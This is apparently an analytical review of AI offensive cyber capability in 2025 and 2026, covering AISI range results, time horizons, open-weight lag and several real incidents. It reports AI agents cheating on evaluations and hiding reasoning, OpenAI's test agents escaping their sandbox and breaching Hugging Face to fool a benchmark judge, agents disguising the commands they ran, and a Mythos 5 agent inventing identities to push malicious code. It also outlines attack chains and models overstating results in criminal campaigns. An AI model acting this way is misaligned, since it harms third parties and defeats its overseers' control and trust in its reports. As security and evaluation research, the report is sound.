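| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

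Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that finishes 6 of 10 could have a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview on this practice network could be due to chance.

The results on Cooling Tower are a second reason to think that the later version of Mythos Preview was better. The most recent models in the paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of Cooling Tower's seven steps, and none got past the third. The April version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but the later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

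### The arithmetic of a long chain

A model can be good at every step of a long attack and still usually fail to finish. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that the agent has the same chance *p* of completing each one, and that a single failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself 32 times:

p³² = 0.30, so p = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

A model needs to be 96.3% reliable at each step to have a 30% chance of finishing the attack, and 98.4% reliable to have a 60% chance. Reducing its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% is therefore enough to double its chance of finishing.

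The same assumptions predict how far the average run should get. The agent completes the first step with probability *p*, the first two with probability *p*², and so on, so the average number of completed steps is the sum of these:

p + p² + p³ + … + p³² ≈ 18

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run. Its three full runs account for 96 of the 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 each. The calculation predicts about 12 for failed runs, so the model seems to have passed the early steps easily and struggled later.

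With only ten runs, this difference could be chance, but other results also suggest that the later steps are harder. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 of them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, should finish about 22% of its runs, but it finished none of ten. The best run completed 22 steps, about two thirds of the total, but the paper estimates that these would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all the steps, which is less than half of the work. That is about 16 minutes per step, compared with 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

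The assumption that one failure ends the run is also too strict, since an agent can usually try again. If it has an 80% chance of completing a step on each of two independent tries, its chance of completing the step is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. This may be part of why larger token budgets help, since they allow more tries.

Skill at single tasks doesn't reliably predict how well a model completes the whole chain. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which each test one skill, but the same version finished The Last Ones less than a third of the time. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes planning problems similar to those that Deng and colleagues found in agents. The step counts don't show whether a run stopped because of a planning problem or because the model couldn't exploit the next flaw.

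### A harder range without a planted route

A network with a planted route is easier to attack in one important way, because the agent can be sure a way through exists. AISI did not plant a route in its next range, "Zero Energy". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the first results.

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps over five months, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. The network has separate sets of accounts for general business, administration and research. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, and security software runs on the machines. The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no network account. AISI told it only to obtain a stored form of the administrator's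 password for the research section, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

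GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but this does not prove that it would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, is far too large to be luck. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

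The five hours in that headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. Some coverage compared it with the five months people spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months were spent building the network, not attacking it. AISI has not said how long the attack would take a person, so the result can't show how much faster the model was than an expert.

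The models succeeded by forming theories about how the protected services worked, testing them with experiments, and combining what they learned from different systems. When existing tools failed, they repaired them or wrote their own. AISI had not seen this kind of research in its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by recognising known weaknesses and applying standard techniques. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence than those ranges that a model can find the links in an attack for itself.

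The models started from an easier position than AISI intended, however. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. AISI therefore treats the runs as if the attacker had already broken in. They are good evidence of what the models can do inside a well-built network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can get in. The next version of the range will test the two separately.

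Other features made the range easier than it might have been. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates log-in secrets, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. These differences could make it easier or harder to attack than a real company, because an attacker has less to search but fewer ways in.

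OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is appropriate for measuring ability, but the results don't predict what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. AISI expects that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

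### Alerts and defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders or defensive software. An agent can scan every machine or try hundreds of passwords without penalty, even if it sets off an alert. On a real network, an intruder may lose all access if this activity is noticed.

A small risk of detection at each step would add up over a long attack. Suppose each of 32 steps carries a 5% chance of an alert that leads someone to remove the intruder. The chance of getting through all 32 without being removed is 0.95³², or about 19%. If detection and failure were independent, a model that finishes 60% of its attacks on an undefended network would then finish about 12%. With a 1% chance of removal per step, it would still finish about 43%.

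Real detection is less uniform, and an agent that had to avoid it would probably behave differently. Its behavior on an undefended range therefore doesn't show how stealthy it could be. To measure that, testers have to turn on monitoring and tell the agent that detection matters.

Zero Energy's machines run automated security software, and both Astra models reached their goal despite it. But no people or AI systems were monitoring the network and responding, so AISI's test can't show whether the models would have escaped a security team's notice or kept their access after someone started looking for them.

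Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have run the most direct tests so far of an active defence on practice networks, using AI defenders that changed settings during the attack. The defenders kept the attacker out of some networks and only reduced the damage on others. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that automated defence cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The company sells security AI, and its figures closely match those from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, so they are probably not independent evidence.

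Irregular measured evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evading detection, barely above the previous 51%. Better attacking skill had apparently not made the model much harder to detect, which is useful evidence for defenders. However, a score of about half on a company's private tests does not mean that a real security team would catch half of all attacks.

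GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets but had a perfect record on Zero Energy, which AISI also describes as hardened. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the targets were different and "hardened" has no standard meaning. It would be unwise to conclude from either test alone that careful security still works or that it no longer does.

AISI has announced plans to add active defences to its ranges. Sperisen and colleagues call for the same change in evaluations generally. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results without waiting for such tests. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI's progress as changing every organisation's risk calculation.

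### Time horizons

Ranges are expensive to build, and for much of this period AISI had only two. It estimates the speed of progress with a larger set of short, self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a web application. It expresses the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes.

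1. AISI assigns each task a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. The model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each.
3. AISI uses the success rates to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits a growth curve to the horizons of the best models at each date and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

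In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The newer rate amounts to nearly sixfold growth in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the earlier rate.

The later estimate does not depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the software engineering results of METR, a US research non-profit. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applies METR's method to five sets of security tasks and finds a doubling time of about five months. It measures horizons at a 50% chance of success, while AISI uses 80%, so only the growth rates can be compared.

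Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. At the faster rate, a horizon would take nearly 26 months, or about five and a half doublings, to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours. But about seven months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at these tasks.

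The same result means that the tasks can no longer measure the best models. To find where a model's success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks long enough for it to start failing, and AISI's longest takes 12 hours. Models with true horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours would both complete nearly every task, so AISI could not tell them apart. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

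AISI keeps the limit partly so that models fail often enough to measure and new results stay comparable with old ones. But the limit also makes the horizons underestimate what someone with a normal budget could achieve. The estimates at the top of the scale are based on six tasks with few human timings, so AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 started a faster trend or were a single jump.

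### How far behind open-weight models are

Mythos Preview's developer could choose who used it, but no one can control who uses an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore have roughly until open-weight models catch up to prepare for attackers using the same abilities without supervision.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from the simulated attack The Last Ones, in which GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting only as far as Claude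 Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

The gap between the two kinds of test is wider for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was already behind the best models of its time. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them. But a real intrusion is a long chain of steps, so the lag on the ranges may matter more for network attacks.

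The open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. One run with Claude Opus 4.6 therefore cost as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated runs would help with attacks that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes completes, but not with those where it always stalls at the same step.

If a lag of 4 to 7 months still applied, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of prediction. It measured the lag against models released before the large jump in April, and open-weight developers may take longer to repeat that jump than they took to repeat earlier progress.

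### Models that break the rules of the test

A high score is misleading if the model got the answer without doing the task. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often this happens in its cyber tests. It defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a target, and the rules limit which systems it may attack.

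AISI used another AI model to search the run records and found that all five models tested had tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
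| Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not the target, including the machine they were running on, or probed the test software for the answer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found in its own records that models had looked up published walkthroughs of the challenges.

The rates count all cheating attempts, including those that failed. For GPT-5.4, they represent 67 of 475 runs. If all of those attempts had succeeded unnoticed, its score could have been up to 14 percentage points too high. AISI says it reviews the records behind its published results by hand and knows of no case in which cheating raised a score. That is a reasonable safeguard, but the reviewers could have missed some cheating, and so could the AI monitor.

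Asking the models what they did is not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none for the relevant action in 87% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would break the rules and then took it anyway.

Some kinds of cheating undermine a test of hacking skill more than others. If a model finds a published solution online, its success is weak evidence that it could break into an unfamiliar network. If it attacks the test system instead of the target, it has failed the assigned task but may still have shown real skill at breaking in. Zero Energy avoided the first problem because the models had no internet access. The router mistake was closer to the second, since it gave the models a way through that the designers had not intended.

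In one of AISI's tests, a mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. After a more serious incident in July 2026, in which agents with internet access acted against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of the agents, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

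## Intrusions by models under evaluation in July 2026

In an earlier and larger incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 9 and 13 July 2026. Nobody had told them to attack it. They were working on tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark and, according to OpenAI's technical report, inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets or solutions that would help. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they escaped the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in other software there.

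Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI published its report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July.

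These accounts show how much of the work people did, which is usually hard to establish after an intrusion. OpenAI's staff chose the benchmark and set up the agents, but nobody picked Hugging Face as a target or guided the attack.

### Four and a half days of activity

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups, according to the replay page of its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The daily figures come from noze's summary of the timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

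| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring possible ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading through internal systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials to explore the internal network and reach source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and removing traces |

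About two thirds of the actions fell on the weekend. The total number of actions is probably higher than reported, because Hugging Face could count only what it recovered, and the agents had encrypted much of their traffic. Investigators found four times as many stolen secrets after working out the encryption as they did with a plain search of the logs.

### The weaknesses in the chain

Hugging Face's servers run programs called workers, which open and process the datasets people upload. The agents got in through these workers and then relied mostly on credentials they found inside. The table simplifies the chain that OpenAI and noze describe.

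| Link | Weakness | What the agents gained | Value to an outsider without the other links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public dataset contained 14 working user credentials | Accounts that could upload data | The rights of ordinary users |
| 2 | An uploaded dataset could make a worker return files from its own machine | Internal credentials and the worker's source code | A leak of information |
| 3 | Text in a dataset's settings could run as code | Control of a worker | Serious, but confined to the worker |
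| 4 | Workers had access to credentials with excessive rights | Full control of the machine running the worker | None |
| 5 | A shared internal account had an administrator's rights by mistake | Control of other groups of machines | None |
| 6 | Compromised machines held keys to the private network and the code store | Access to more internal systems and private source code | None |

Link 3 would count as severe on its own because it lets a stranger run code on a company's servers. The last three links are minor only in the sense that an outsider could not use them without first getting in. Link 5 widened the damage the most. Noze reports that at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, one stolen credential for the shared account gave the agents administrator rights over several groups of machines. An ordinary error in setting up the account made this possible.

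Another agent gained the same foothold but got much less far with properly restricted credentials, which suggests how much such errors mattered. This agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and ran code on a worker through link 3. It obtained temporary credentials for the underlying machine, but these had limited rights, and the system refused when it tried to read secrets elsewhere.

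OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrator access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also listed about 54 internal systems that the shared account could reach. They later joined the company's private network, from which they could connect to 181 devices, though this does not mean they controlled them. This is direct evidence that models can map a real network from the inside and use what they find. It does not show how well they can recover source code from a binary, because link 2 gave the agents readable source code.

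### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 workers and had full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud services, the private network and the staff messaging system.

The models took much less customer data than this access might suggest. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. They also read operational records of searches on the dataset server. They read an internal database without changing it, and network records rule out large-scale copying. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and its published software packages still matched their expected fingerprints.

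The agents came closest to harming Hugging Face's users on 13 July, when one agent changed a private code repository and proposed that the company adopt the change. The proposal triggered the automatic tests that run on new code, which gave the agent another place to run its own code. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a released product.

The limited damage is weak evidence about Hugging Face's defences, because the agents were not trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said the agents only ever asked the cloud service to simulate destructive commands, not run them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). An attacker with the same access who wanted to delete data or demand a ransom might have done far more harm.

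### How the companies noticed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when the language models it uses to sort security alerts connected several alerts. Noze writes that several security tools had detected signs of the attack while it was under way, but that nothing had raised the priority of those signs or connected them in time. The agents were still active about 40 hours after they had taken over the shared account. Their activity ended after the security team cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

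The company then used AI to investigate. It first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in the test environment and responders had traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Because each company had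 found these credentials separately, the match is good evidence that both were describing the same intrusion.

### How the case compares with simulations

Unlike most practice networks, Hugging Face's systems contained no planted route, and the agents had to choose their own targets. The flaws in its dataset processing were not public, so the models could not have learned about them in training. Hugging Face also had working security tools and staff, which AISI's first ranges lacked.

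The agents also got deeper into the network than would be expected from the trials of ARTEMIS and of the model that Yu and colleagues ran on its own, but they had advantages that those systems lacked.

OpenAI describes the main model as an internal research prototype, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company never meant to release it and stopped using it on 25 July. GPT-5.6 Sol is available to the public, but the version in the tests ran with reduced safeguards and without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Like AISI's Zero Energy results, the case is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could have got the models to do.

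Hugging Face's timeline refers to a single agent, but Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, counts about 1,200. These agents were supposed to be working separately but shared information through an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the main board carried more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

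Sharing can make a large difference to a chain of flaws. Suppose a chain has four flaws and an agent has a 10% chance of finding each.

| | Chance that 50 agents complete the chain |
|---|---|
| Each works alone and must find all four links | 1 − (1 − 0.1⁴)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% |
| They share every discovery, so each link needs only one finder | (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)⁴ ≈ 98% |

The real agents passed links to each other in this way. One posted the 14 user credentials on the board, and others copied the technique for reading a worker's files. One agent confirmed that a dataset could run code on a worker but did not use the flaw, and code ran there soon afterwards. However, OpenAI attributes the main chain to one agent running the research model, so sharing may have mattered less at Hugging Face than in the calculation. Nobody has reported how far that agent would have got without the board.

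Running hundreds of agents also takes a lot of computing power. If each of the 700 agents had cost $85, the same as one of AISI's 100-million-token runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the total would have been about $60,000. The real figure could be very different, because the research model is not for sale and the runs may have been much longer or shorter. On this estimate, organised criminals could afford a similar number of agents if they had a comparable model.

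Most of the 17,613 actions failed, according to Forlini. This makes the agents look less skilful, but the failures hardly hindered them because no one removed them from the network until the fifth day. With quicker alerts, the failures could have exposed them much earlier.

There is also some doubt about the records. In about 7% of the transcripts that the outside investigators studied, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. Cotra describes these as small and fairly obvious tests, but says more extensive deception would be hard to rule out. The main facts of the intrusion do not depend on the transcripts alone, because Hugging Face could compare the agents' activity with its own logs.

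Those logs were less useful for explaining why the agents attacked. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. The outside investigators found that the agents had already worked out a way to get the secret in any ExploitGym task, but expected the benchmark's automatic judge to reject it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the judge so they could fool it.

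### A new kind of attacker or familiar moves

Security specialists disagree about how much of this was new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says only the autonomy was new and calls the techniques mundane, because any defender would recognise a chain of exposed credentials and unknown flaws. The article also advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborated it. That was reasonable in July, when OpenAI had released few details, but Hugging Face's timeline and the outside investigation have since corroborated much of the story.

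Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, goes further and blames the way OpenAI ran its tests. He argues that almost every apparent model capability in OpenAI's report came from the model and its environment together. The agents could cooperate, for example, because OpenAI had given them all access to the same storage. This is a strong argument about how the agents got out and began to work together, but it explains less of what they did at Hugging Face, where they found a way through systems OpenAI had not designed. A criminal who wanted agents to cooperate could also simply give them a shared message board.

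In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Hugging Face writes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A person could have found and used the same flaws, but agents can test more paths and replace a failed one sooner. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, agrees that most of the weaknesses in recent AI intrusions were ordinary and that the change was in the attackers' persistence.

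Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found hundreds that formed teams and divided up the work. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the others could learn something. She considers the incident far more severe than any earlier one on public record. Schneier, a security expert who had no part in the investigation, called it "really impressive cyberoffense work" in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026).

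These views conflict less than they appear to, because one mainly describes the flaws and the other the attacker. The flaws were familiar. Leaked credentials and accounts with too many rights have helped intruders for decades, and the usual repairs would have broken this chain too. But in earlier intrusions, people had to work out which of many small findings fitted together. At Hugging Face, software did this over a weekend, on an unfamiliar network and without guidance.

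Barry argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, written for Epoch AI, that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. AISI's results fit this view, since two publicly announced models had completed its simulated attack on a company by then. The results provided less evidence about how hundreds of agents would behave together, because the tests scored each run separately.

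### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's own incident began on 25 July, less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The institute was comparing two practice networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape to get online. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

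| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by an agent running Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent studied the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

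The agent also tried to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run its code by sending them files and messages. One recipient was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. As at Hugging Face, agents passed on what they had learned. One left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

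The agents combined several stages of an attack, but they also needed people's trust and attention, and their most serious attempts failed at that point. At Hugging Face, the successful steps were all between machines, which accepted any valid credential however the agents had obtained it. This is a reason to require a person's approval for important changes, though not a strong one. AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on someone being alert.

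The test conditions also make it hard to generalise from the incident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the task without going outside its limits, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. These conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or whether they thought the whole situation was part of the test.

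AISI cites recent incidents at Anthropic, along with its own and OpenAI's, as signs that capable agents can cause harm in research settings without anyone intending to misuse them. Of the two July cases described here, only the one at Hugging Face shows agents completing an attack on a real organisation through a long chain of flaws.

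## Criminal and state attacks that used AI

After the Hugging Face intrusion, both the agents' developer and the victim published what they knew. Deliberate attackers don't publish accounts of their attacks, so most reports of criminals or spies using AI come from one side only, usually the company whose model they used, the victim, or a security firm.

### What a case report can show

An AI company can read the requests its customers sent, including those from failed attacks, but it can't see what attackers did with other tools or with open-weight models run on their own machines. A victim can see the commands arriving on its network but not who or what wrote them. Security firms and government agencies can compare traces from several victims, but only for intrusions that somebody noticed. Most failed attacks go unrecorded, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

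Investigators also have to estimate how much of an attack AI carried out. Speed alone is a poor sign, since ordinary scanning programs have sent many requests a second for decades. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists better signs, such as an attacker that rapidly changes a failed request or immediately uses a password it has just found. A simple script tends to repeat a failed request or stop, while an AI agent can read the error message and try something else. A skilled person can do this too, but more slowly.

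### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic published the first detailed cases. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

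Claude Code scanned thousands of gateways that let staff connect from home, collected credentials, and helped the criminal explore the victims' networks. It disguised attack tools as ordinary Microsoft programs and suggested new disguises when the first ones failed. It sorted the stolen data, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

The criminal gave the model a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic says the model still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take, but does not list the steps that the criminal approved. It gives the ransom demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage, but says in another that they sometimes exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether anyone paid or how many of the 17 break-ins it confirmed. It also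 doesn't mention the model falsely claiming success, which is weak evidence that this never happened. The attack summaries and ransom note it published are simulations, so they illustrate its account but are not evidence for it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

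The operators built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Mapping | Listed services and possible flaws at several targets at once | Little after the initial instructions |
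| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Whether to go ahead with the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tested where each one worked | Whether to use the credentials, and whether to enter sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the results by value | What to copy out and keep |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. These figures depend on what one counts. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operators for two to ten minutes, so people supplied about 1% to 14% of the working time. But those minutes included the decision to attack. The operators had also written the software that tracked each attack and moved it from one stage to the next, and an estimate based on the pace and number of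 requests could easily leave out that work.

In one successful intrusion, Claude mapped the victim's internal network across several address ranges and identified its databases and other valuable systems. This is direct evidence that a 2025 model could map a real network, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it checked the map against the victim's records.

The model often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check all its results. ARTEMIS made a similar mistake in the university trial when it reported a failed log-in as successful. Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but the models of late 2026 may make fewer of them.

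Outsiders could verify little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no network addresses or file fingerprints that other companies could have looked for in their logs. By comparison, the FBI's notice of December 2026 lists about 100 addresses. SANS Internet Storm Center later advised waiting for corroboration of OpenAI's story, which would have been sensible here too. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and gave information to the authorities and industry partners, so better evidence may exist in private. The company also had mixed motives. It was admitting that its safeguards had failed, but also showing how capable its model was and recommending it to defenders.

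### Ready-made attack frameworks in 2026

The spies of 2025 had to build their own framework, but attackers in 2026 could download ARTEX, an open-source program for automated penetration testing released that July. The user describes a goal in words, and AI agents turn it into commands. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the bureau's warnings, reports that attackers were misusing ARTEX within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October but kept spreading. A search of internet scans from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after 8 October. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

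CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is the strongest official confirmation that such tools work in real attacks. The agency says it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX, a similar tool called Cairn, and others. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. CISA describes the frameworks as driven by large language models, so the phrase "super intelligence" in these CISA and FBI notices does not imply a new kind of system.

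CISA did not say how many incidents it meant, and a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). Greig lists recent breaches at nine US federal bodies, and incident response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Neither fact shows how many of the attackers used AI. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe intruders used ARTEX at three of the nine bodies, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

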